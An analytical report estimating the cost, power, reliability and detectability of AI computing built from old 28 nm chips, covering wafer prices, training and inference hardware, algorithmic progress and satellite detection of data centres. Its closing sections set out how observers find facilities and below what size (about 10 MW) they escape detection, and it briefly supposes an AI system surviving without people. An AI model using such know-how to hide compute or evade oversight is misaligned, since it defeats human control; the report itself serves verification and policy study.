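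The model begins with the price of a wafer. CSET fitted a trend to the construction costs and capacities of TSMC's 300 mm factories. For 5 nm, the trend gives an investment of $16,746 per wafer of annual capacity. CSET assumed that 25.29% of the remaining investment depreciates each year, or $4,235 per wafer. TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018 show depreciation at 24.93% of revenue, so dividing $4,235 by 0.2493 gives a selling price of $16,988. For older nodes, CSET first reduced the investment to allow for the years since production began, then applied the same two percentages, which gives $2,891 for a 28 nm wafer.

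3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes the hypothetical chip that the model uses, which has 90.7 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres at 5 nm. CSET's prices imply 71 usable chips per wafer, or $238 each. A 28 nm wafer holds only enough transistors for about six such chips, at $453 each. No factory could print the 28 nm version in one piece, so $453 is the price of an equal number of transistors rather than of a single chip.

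CSET then added the costs of design, packaging and electricity. The table shows three of its nine nodes.

| Cost per chip | 90 nm | 28 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry's price | $2,433 | $453 | $238 |
| Design, spread over 5 million chips | $630 | $135 | $108 |
| Packaging and testing | $815 | $152 | $80 |
| Electricity per year | $9,667 | $2,320 | $194 |
| Total over three years | $32,900 | $7,700 | $1,010 |

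The figure of 33 is the 90 nm total divided by the 5 nm total. The same division for 28 nm gives 7.6, so quoting 33 as the penalty for using 28 nm chips overstates it more than fourfold.

Electricity accounts for most of the difference. On the day of purchase, the 28 nm chip costs only 1.7 times as much as the 5 nm one. The ratio of total costs rises with each year of use towards a limit of 12, the ratio of the two electricity bills. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a companion paper, also uses a three-year life and says state-of-the-art chips, which it defines as 16 nm or below, are at least ten times more cost-effective than old ones.

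Buteau warns in *Compute Is Not a Commodity* against treating the 33 as a constant, because the figure depends on the reference chip, how busy the chip is, the price of electricity and the overhead of the building.

### Jones's objection, and a larger problem

*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Scotten Jones, 2020) argued that CSET's wafer prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. Jones's company sells a competing cost model, but the criticism is specific. TSMC writes off equipment in equal amounts over five years and buildings over ten. By 2020 its 90 nm equipment was therefore fully written off, and even new 5 nm capacity was losing less than 20% of its value a year, not 25%.

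CSET's fixed percentages also don't reflect how foundries set prices. Once a factory has paid off its equipment, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, but the foundry doesn't pass all of the saving on to customers, so profit margins are higher on old nodes than on new ones. A model that uses the same margin for every node will underestimate the price of old wafers.

Other price estimates only partly support Jones. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $2,000 at 90 nm, $3,000 at 28 nm and $16,000 at 5 nm. The 90 nm price is about a fifth above CSET's, and the other two are close to CSET's. But EmbeddedRelated divided TSMC's 5 nm revenue in early 2022 by reported shipments and got only $8,300 a wafer, half of CSET's price. Epoch AI now uses $17,500, so 5 nm wafers are expensive today even if they cost less in 2022.

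Jones's objection to CSET's chip prices weakens CSET's method but doesn't much affect its conclusion. Jones doesn't give the size of the errors, writing only that the prices aren't off by an order of magnitude. If old chips really cost twice what CSET estimated and 5 nm chips cost half, the advantage of 5 nm would rise from 33-fold to 40-fold over 90 nm and from 7.6-fold to 9.2-fold over 28 nm, which would slightly strengthen the conclusion.

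The electricity figures are more questionable. CSET estimates that a 28 nm chip uses 12 times as much energy as a 5 nm chip for the same work. The scaling estimate for the H100 gave a factor of about 4, and comparing the M40 with the H100 on 32-bit arithmetic gave 3.5. CSET seems to have multiplied together the savings that foundries advertise for each new node, which real chips seldom achieve in full. With a factor of 4, the 28 nm chip would use $776 of electricity a year, its three-year total cost would be about $3,070, and the cost advantage of 5 nm would shrink from 7.6 to 3.0. The choice of energy factor changes the result far more than any plausible error in the wafer prices.

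It is also unclear whether newer transistors are cheaper. In CSET's model, the price per transistor nearly halves between 28 nm and 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah in which the cost per transistor has stayed flat or risen since 28 nm. If Shah is right, a builder using 28 nm pays no more per transistor, but the transistors are slower and use more power.

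### What a million H100e would cost today

At $3,000 each, the 160,000 28 nm wafers in the low case would cost $480 million, not much more than the $350 million for the wafers in an equivalent set of Blackwell chips. A builder that owned its factory might pay less. *Economic and Embodied Energy Analysis of Integrated Circuit Manufacturing Processes* puts manufacturing costs at $1 to $5 per square centimetre, or roughly $700 to $3,500 for a 300 mm wafer. The set of masks that carry the pattern of a 28 nm chip costs about $1.2 million, by EmbeddedRelated's estimate, which adds less than $8 to the cost of each wafer.

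The rest of the machine costs far more, though its prices are less certain. The estimates below use a common rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt of IT power for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and assume $2,000 for each host computer. They allow $100 per TPU, $160 per M40 and $700 per TPUv3 for packaging, memory and board. The TPUv3 figure is higher because of its high-bandwidth memory. The estimates leave out the network, which makes the old hardware look cheaper than it would be.

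The estimate uses an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what American industry pays. It adds 30% for cooling and losses and sets average use at 70% of capacity. For the first TPU, it instead uses Google's measurement of what the servers draw when busy.

| For one million H100e | First TPU | TPUv3 at 28 nm | Tesla M40 | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
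| Packaging, memory and boards | $2 billion | $6 billion | $23 billion | – |
| Host computers | $11 billion | $2 billion | $36 billion | – |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $53 billion | $100 billion | $540 billion | – |
| Total purchase | $66 billion | $108 billion | $607 billion | $32 billion |
| Electricity per year | $2.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $34 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Purchase plus three years' electricity | $73 billion | $127 billion | $710 billion | $34 billion |

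The Blackwell total is the capital cost of Colossus 2, scaled to the target. It includes Nvidia's profit, whereas the totals in the other columns are closer to the cost of production, so the gap in resources is wider than the gap between the totals.

Running costs differ more than purchase costs. The rebuilt TPUv3 costs 3.4 times as much as the Blackwell cluster to buy but 12 times as much to power. Over three years, electricity is a small part of the total in every column. CSET found the opposite, but it compared the electricity bill with the price of a bare chip and left out the building around it. If we count only wafers and three years of electricity, roughly as CSET did, the rebuilt TPUv3 costs ten times as much as the Blackwell cluster, the first TPU 3.6 times and the M40 56 times.

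Most of the purchase price of an old-chip cluster therefore goes on the capacity to deliver power and remove heat. In the low case, free wafers would cut the price by less than 1%, while limiting how much power the servers can draw would cut it far more. The table's low case includes the cost of 5.3 GW of IT capacity, although the busy servers use about 2.4 GW. If the builder could cap their draw at that level, the buildings would cost $24 billion. The whole purchase would cost about $37 billion, not far above the price of Colossus 2, although this cluster would still be unable to train a model.

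These sums are large, but within what the AI industry already expects to spend. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend up to 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. The rebuilt TPUv3 cluster would need slightly more than 9 GW to provide about as much computing as a single site had in 2026.

Past purchase prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of a new 28 nm chip. The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI. If transistors haven't become cheaper, little of that gain comes from cheaper silicon, and a new 28 nm design could achieve much of the rest.

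### Something breaks every eight seconds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, over 54 days, the training job for Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

At one interruption for every 2,112 chip-days, 21.5 million TPUs would have about 10,200 interruptions a day, or one every 8.5 seconds, and 145 million M40s would have one every 1.3 seconds. A million H100s would have one about every three minutes, so operators of modern clusters face a milder version of this problem.

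The estimated interruption rate for old chips may be too high. A TPU draws about 40 W, has no stacked memory and runs cool, which should make it more reliable than an H100. If interruptions scale with IT power rather than the number of chips, the low case would have about one a minute. But the low case's 5.4 million servers also have power supplies, fans and cables that can fail, and Meta's job ran on only about 2,000 servers.

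For training, the interval between failures matters more than the number of dead chips. When one chip fails in an ordinary training job, all the others stop and the job restarts from its last saved copy. The share of time lost is roughly

√(2δ/M) + R/M

where δ is the time it takes to save a copy, M the average time between failures and R the time to restart. The first term covers both the saving and the work lost since the last copy, if the operator saves at the best interval. With one minute to save, five minutes to restart and a failure every hour, the job loses about 27% of its time. At Meta's rate, a failure every hour corresponds to about 50,700 chips. That many TPUs equal only 2,400 H100e.

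A single job on all 21.5 million chips would make no progress, because the next failure would come before the job had restarted. The builder would need software that keeps the rest of the machine running while a failed part is replaced, or would have to split the work among hundreds of loosely connected groups of chips. Running finished models is much easier, because a trillion-parameter model fits on 117 TPUs. At Meta's failure rate, a group of that size would go 18 days between failures, and a failure in one group wouldn't affect the others.

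Many interruptions are fixed with a restart or a new cable, so the builder needs fewer spare chips than there are interruptions. If half of the interruptions require a new accelerator, the builder replaces 8.6% of the chips each year. In the low case, this is 155,000 TPUs a month, made from about 1,150 wafers. A cluster of M40s would need a million replacements a month, made from 18,000 wafers.

Accelerators also wear out. Replacing the whole stock every six years would take another 2,200 wafers a month for the TPUs and 35,000 for the M40s. Altogether, upkeep would use about 4% of Fab 12A's output in the low case and 61% in the high case.

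A stock of spares would cover the delay in making new ones. Six months' worth for the low case is 930,000 cards, about 4% of the number in use. Fitting 5,100 replacements a day, at half an hour each, would take about 320 technicians working eight-hour shifts.

The wafers are easy to supply only while the factory stays open. Jones's cost model includes hundreds of consumable materials, along with blank wafers, ultrapure water, gas, waste disposal and equipment maintenance. A builder who had stockpiled two months of TPU wafers could finish the cluster but then gradually lose its chips. Without replacements, an 8.6% annual loss would leave about 64% of the chips after five years, even before wear became serious.

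### Electricity for the cluster and its factory

The low case would use about 27 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, slightly less than Ireland. The rebuilt TPUv3 would use 80 TWh, about as much as Belgium, and the M40 would use 430 TWh, nearly as much as Germany. A Blackwell cluster of the same capacity would use 7 TWh.

How much this would strain the electricity supply depends on the country. China consumes roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so the first two would add less than 1% to its demand and the M40s about 4%. But even China would have to build power stations or major transmission lines to deliver several gigawatts to one site, and spreading the chips over many sites would make it harder to use them for a single training run.

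The chip factory adds very little to the electricity demand. A 28 nm line uses roughly one kilowatt-hour per square centimetre of silicon, or about 700 kWh per wafer, so Fab 12A would draw around 85 MW at full output. Old equipment could use considerably more. *Fab Energy Analysis* found that between 1997 and 2011 the energy production tools used per unit of output halved, while the energy for everything else in the factory fell to a quarter.

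The low case needs 380,000 wafers, including those for the host processors. Making them at 700 kWh each would take about 270 gigawatt-hours, which the finished cluster would use in less than four days. Even at five times the energy per wafer, making the chips would take less electricity than running the cluster for three weeks.

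## Smaller targets: one training run, or a set number of running models

A builder who wants only to train one good model, or to run a fixed number of copies of it, needs far less than the reference target of a million H100e. Training a model on the scale of most Claude models of 2026 would use about 3% of that capacity for 100 days. A trained model with a trillion parameters would run, though slowly, on 125 of Google's first-generation TPUs.

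### One training run

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic published a partial figure in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

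On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and he works with 3 × 10^26 for one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. The figure therefore suits a strong 2026 model, though perhaps not the strongest.

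A training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires 1.16 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips need a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second. A million H100s working at 16 bits would finish the same run in about three days.

The table gives the hardware for the M40, the TPUv3 rebuilt at 28 nm, and the H100. IT power includes hosts and shared equipment, in the same proportions as before.

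| For 10^26 operations | Tesla M40 | TPUv3 at 28 nm | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 100 days | 4.2 million | 235,000 | 29,000 |
| Wafers | 73,000 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Chip power | 1,060 MW | 163 MW | 20 MW |
| IT power | 1,600 MW | 290 MW | 44 MW |
| Chips, two years | 580,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| Wafers | 10,000 | 960 | 100 |
| Chip power | 145 MW | 22 MW | 3 MW |
| IT power | 220 MW | 40 MW | 6 MW |

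Two years is 7.3 times as long as 100 days, so a two-year run needs 7.3 times fewer chips but the same total energy. Switching from M40s to the rebuilt TPUv3, a purpose-built chip, saves nearly as much power as extending the M40 run from 100 days to two years. A builder who has both the better chip and two years needs under a thousand wafers. UMC's Fab 12A could produce that many in a morning, although each wafer takes weeks or months to go through the factory.

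The slower run would also be interrupted less often because it uses fewer chips. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 32,000 chips would have an interruption about every 95 minutes. With the same saving and restart times as before, the job would lose about 20% of its time and take two and a half years instead of two. The 100-day run, with 235,000 chips, would be interrupted every 13 minutes and lose nearly 80% of its time. With 4.2 million M40s, something would fail every 43 seconds, before the job could restart.

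The 40% utilisation is also optimistic for the old chips. We estimated earlier that communication between M40s would cut their utilisation to 17%, and at that rate the 100-day run would take 10 million of them and 2.5 GW for the chips alone. By the same reasoning, the rebuilt TPUv3's utilisation would fall only to about 34%, because just eight of them replace each H100.

The two-year run on rebuilt TPUv3s also needs about one petabyte of high-bandwidth memory, as much as 13,000 H100s contain. A builder could stockpile that before losing access to the suppliers. But 4,000 H100s could do the run in the same two years on 6 MW, so a builder who can stockpile the memory might do better to stockpile finished chips. The 28 nm route only makes sense for a builder who can get the memory but not the chips, or who expects to need replacements for longer than a stockpile would last.

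### Whether 10^26 operations would be enough

A builder with less skill than Anthropic might need far more computation to train an equally good model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in how much computation they need to reach a given capability. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large that advantage is. In the worst case, the training run would need 61 times 10^26 operations, which would take the entire reference target, built from TPUv3s, about six months.

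Making a model also takes computing capacity beyond the final run. Researchers try out ideas on smaller runs first, and some runs fail. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the larger model's computation isn't counted in the smaller one's total. A builder working from a published recipe could skip many of the experiments, but would still need some to get the recipe working on unfamiliar chips.

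Matching a single training run near the 2025 frontier would take much less hardware than matching a frontier cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and counts both as near the frontier in 2025. The larger run would take 12,000 rebuilt TPUv3s and about 15 MW for 100 days. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, a limit that 2,400 of these chips could reach in the same time with 3 MW.

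### Running a finished model

A builder who already has a model can skip training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The parameters of the best openly published models take up about one terabyte. Anyone can download them, and a copy of a secret model would be no harder to transfer.

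A trillion parameters at 8 bits each fill one terabyte. Suppose the model uses only 50 billion of them for any one token. Many current designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, because they divide most of them into blocks called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few experts for each token. The chips have to store every expert but read only the chosen ones.

Such a model needs at least 117 TPUs, which would have almost no memory left over. A group of 125 would have about 74 gigabytes left for the data that the model keeps about each conversation. Each card and its share of a busy server draw 96 W, so the group would draw 12 kW, about as much as a few electric ovens. Its peak operations per second would equal those of 5.8 H100s, fewer than the 16 that the proposed agreement would allow outside monitored facilities.

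Memory bandwidth then sets a ceiling on speed. Each card reads 34 gigabytes per second, so 125 cards read 4,250. Each token needs 50 gigabytes of parameters:

4,250 / 50 = 85 tokens per second

That is much faster than anyone reads. Thirteen H100s holding the same model could produce at most about 870 tokens per second on roughly 20 kW. The M40, an old graphics card, also does better than the TPU here. Each M40 has 12 gigabytes of faster memory, so 84 of them would hold the model and could produce about 480 tokens per second. Their combined power limit is 21 kW, or 28 kW with their hosts.

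The cards can reach the ceiling of 85 tokens per second only if all 125 read at the same time, which is difficult to arrange for a single conversation. The simplest way to divide a model is to give each card a few of its layers, but a token has to pass through the layers in order, so only one card works at a time and each token takes 50 / 34, or about 1.5 seconds. To get near 85 tokens per second, the builder has to cut every layer into 125 slices, and the cards have to exchange results within each layer. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges in each would need 120 exchanges per token. At a tenth of a millisecond each, they would add 12 milliseconds to the 12 that reading takes, and the speed would fall to about 42 tokens per second. The exchanges might well take longer between TPUs, which have no direct links.

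The ceiling also leaves out the data the model stores about a conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Google's TPU predates the transformer, the structure behind current language models, so the host processors would probably have to do some of the steps that the TPU's integer arithmetic handles badly.

Reading the user's prompt would be less of a problem. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 10^15 operations, which the group could finish in under a second even at 12% of its peak speed.

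### A thousand copies and a million

If every conversation runs on a separate copy of the model, the hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of copies. A thousand copies need 125,000 TPUs, fewer than a thousand wafers and 12 MW. A million copies need 125 million TPUs and 12 GW, nearly six times as many cards as the low case for the reference target.

Serving several conversations from one copy, or batching, reduces this greatly, but less quickly than it would for a model that uses all of its parameters for every token. Two conversations usually use different experts, so the cards must read most of the parameters for each one separately. If each token uses a random 5% of the parameters, ten conversations together use about 40% of them. The group's total output rises only from 85 to about 106 tokens per second, and each conversation slows to about 11. Batching helps much more once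 there are so many conversations that the cards read nearly the whole model at every step, because an extra conversation then adds hardly any reading of parameters.

Memory limits how many conversations the builder can run at once. If each conversation needs one gigabyte of stored data, 125 cards have room for only 74 conversations, which together would get about 300 tokens per second. Doubling the number of cards to 250 leaves over a terabyte free, enough for 1,000 conversations, and raises total output about 14-fold, to roughly 4,250 tokens per second.

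| Conversations at once | One copy each, up to 85 tokens per second | 1,000 to a copy, up to 4 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125,000 TPUs, 12 MW | 250 TPUs, 24 kW |
| 1 million | 125 million TPUs, 12 GW | 250,000 TPUs, 24 MW |

A million conversations therefore need 24 MW at four tokens a second, or 12 GW at the faster speed. Four tokens a second is a little slower than most people read, which would be tedious in a chatbot but possibly acceptable for a program that works unattended for days. The links between cards also matter much less at this pace, because the 12 milliseconds of exchanges in the example above are short compared with a step that takes a quarter of a second.

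A TPU with the GDDR5 memory that Google's engineers modelled would raise the figure from four tokens to about 20 for little extra power. Neither version comes close to using its arithmetic circuits fully, which would take about 27,000 conversations per copy of the model. That is 20 times as many as for a model that uses every parameter for every token.

The weakest assumption is that each conversation needs one gigabyte. A program working through a large set of documents could need many times that, and the number of conversations per card would fall in proportion.

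### Less computation for the same capability

These counts are all for 2026 models, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. The steepest reported declines are in price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest for newly reached scores, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

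An old-chip builder can't count on 13-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes falling prices to better hardware, competition between companies and better algorithms, and only better algorithms would help someone whose chips stay the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate for running models that excludes hardware improvements, about 3.2-fold a year. After pooling it with three estimates for training, Tadepalli settles on 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

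For training, the usual central figure is sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and k for how much extra computation helps. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for other models, and among the leading ones it rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

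The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a k of 0.12 and a fall of about 20-fold a year. Across the three generations, the plausible range is from no improvement to 50-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

If the rate of sixfold a year held for two years, a training run that needs 10^26 operations now would need 2.8 × 10^24. A cluster of 6,500 rebuilt TPUv3s could do that in 100 days on about 8 MW. If the rate were threefold a year, finishing in the same time would take 26,000 chips and about 32 MW.

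This also changes the case for a very slow run. Suppose a run would take D years with today's methods, and the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year. A builder who waits t years before starting finishes after

T = t + D / g^t

With D at two years and g at six, the best plan is to wait about eight and a half months and then train for seven. That takes 15 months in total, nine fewer than starting at once. With g at three, the best plan still saves about four months. A builder could also start early and adopt some improvements during the run, but the two-year run in the table makes most sense for a builder who expects no improvements.

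A builder who is cut off could well be in that situation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that the leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods. These now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, and independent discovery, so a builder in hiding might get them late or never.

Some of the improvements may also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with the older design they replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if progress generally works this way, a developer with fixed hardware would eventually gain little from new algorithms.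 But it adds that a lasting shortage might push researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, which few have had much reason to do.

However, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the computation needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, with the largest gains below the frontier. A builder who only wants last year's capability could therefore need much less computation.

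### Rivals get the same improvements

Better algorithms help everyone who has them, including the owners of modern chips. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each person reach a higher level than before. The developer with the most computing capacity benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone, so it tends to reach each new capability first.

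The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the capability gap between two developers' models. If both developers use the same algorithms, b is the same for both, and the gap is k times the logarithm of the ratio of their computation. Better algorithms, if both use them, improve both models equally, so the gap stays the same.

If a builder with 235,000 rebuilt TPUv3s and a rival with a million H100s each train a model for 100 days at the same utilisation, the rival uses 34 times as much computation. That puts the rival's model ahead by 0.168 × ln 34, or 0.59 units, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The frontier moves 0.55 units a year, so the builder, using chip technology from 2011, starts roughly a year behind.

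The one-year gap would widen, though, because rivals keep buying hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on fixed hardware, against 0.55 for the frontier. A builder who started a year behind would be about 1.3 units behind after three years without new chips, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar picture for computation, multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms, then rounding the result down to tenfold. A builder with fixed hardware would get only the threefold gain from algorithms.

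How much this matters depends on what the model is for. In trading, or in attacking and defending computer networks, a model that would have been superb three years earlier may be of little use against a better one. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some other tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program gains almost nothing. A builder who needs to run a power station or a chip factory may be in a similar position, since the machinery doesn't get harder to operate when somebody else trains a better model. Some dangerous uses also depend on absolute capability. A model that can help design a biological weapon remains dangerous even if other people have much better models, because those models may not be able to find a cure.

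More copies can't always make up for a weaker model. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited copies can raise research output by no more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most sixfold. One that can do 90% of them could raise it about 370-fold, given enough copies. A builder with a weak model soon reaches a point where more wafers don't help. The limit also assumes that people do the remaining tasks. For an AI trying to survive without any people, the same equations give an output of zero until it can do every task itself.

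## Whether such a facility would be noticed

Other countries would almost certainly notice a facility that matched a million H100e with 28 nm chips, because it would need at least 5.3 GW of IT power, more than four times as much as the largest AI site of 2026. A cluster that trains one good model would probably also be big enough to find, but running one copy of a finished model takes only about 12 kW, no more than a busy restaurant uses. Detection matters mainly to a state hiding from inspectors or rivals, and would not matter to an AI system that had outlived all people.

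### How researchers find data centres

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers hear of most sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre nearby in New Albany, Ohio.

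From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse. What gives it away is the equipment outside: rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling units with fans on top. The cooling units are the most useful, because nearly all the electricity that enters the building leaves it as heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, size and fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

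IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit works out at about 212 MW.

Misidentifying cooling units can make a power estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

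Satellite images can also show when a site starts running. Epoch AI has followed Huawei's Horinger campus since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. It concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because spinning fans leave coloured smears in the images. Images from March 2026 seemed to show water vapour above the first building's cooling towers but none above a second building, where a crane was still standing. The first building had only 42 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100 equivalents, so outsiders can follow a fairly small site filled with weak chips. But Huawei wasn't hiding it, and construction had begun with an official ceremony.

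Published figures differ on how much of the world's AI computing capacity Epoch AI has located, mostly because its database has grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Those sites had about 15% of the computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

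The definitions also differ slightly. The 15% is a share of capacity delivered, while the 46% is a share of capacity deployed, and Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, applies the 15% to the number of chips instead of their computing capacity.

Epoch AI mostly includes sites that will reach about 100 MW and opened in 2024 or later, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Much of the missing capacity is therefore in places it hasn't tried to search, so none of these percentages measures how often a search succeeds.

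### Two construction sites seen from orbit

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what outsiders can learn about two known sites. One is Khazna's 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the first phase.

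The other is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two of its substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third, visible in the images, was about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had permits for only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

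Both cases show that it's hard to misrepresent a large site once people are watching it. They are much weaker evidence that such a site would be found, since the analyst knew where to look. According to the Federation's report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic and smaller centres may occupy ordinary commercial premises.

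A facility full of old chips would be easier to notice because it would be larger and take longer to build. Ajman's plan puts 100 MW on ten hectares. At that ratio, enough of Google's first TPUs to match a million H100s would cover more than five square kilometres, over 50 times the area planned in Ajman. Even a typical data centre takes 18 to 30 months from plan to opening.

### How small a site can be found

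The best evidence on searching without a tip-off comes from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites, with none between 3.2 and 10 MW, are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so the result above 10 MW could be based on a handful of sites or hundreds.

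They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters just as much in a real search. If a country had a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, the building can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At 100 kW, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

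Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100e are still mostly detectable and that detection gets much harder below that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives nearly the same assessment. It describes sites of more than 100,000 H100e as hard to hide and says intelligence services could probably locate those of around 10,000. It describes detection at 1,000 as uncertain and says the search would likely become quite difficult below 100. Its schedule for finding and registering clusters starts with those above 10,000 H100e on the first day and allows two years for the smallest.

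The agreement between these two sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because Koopmanschap and Barten build on the earlier proposal and acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. Deliberate concealment would make all these limits less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it could leave even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e undiscovered.

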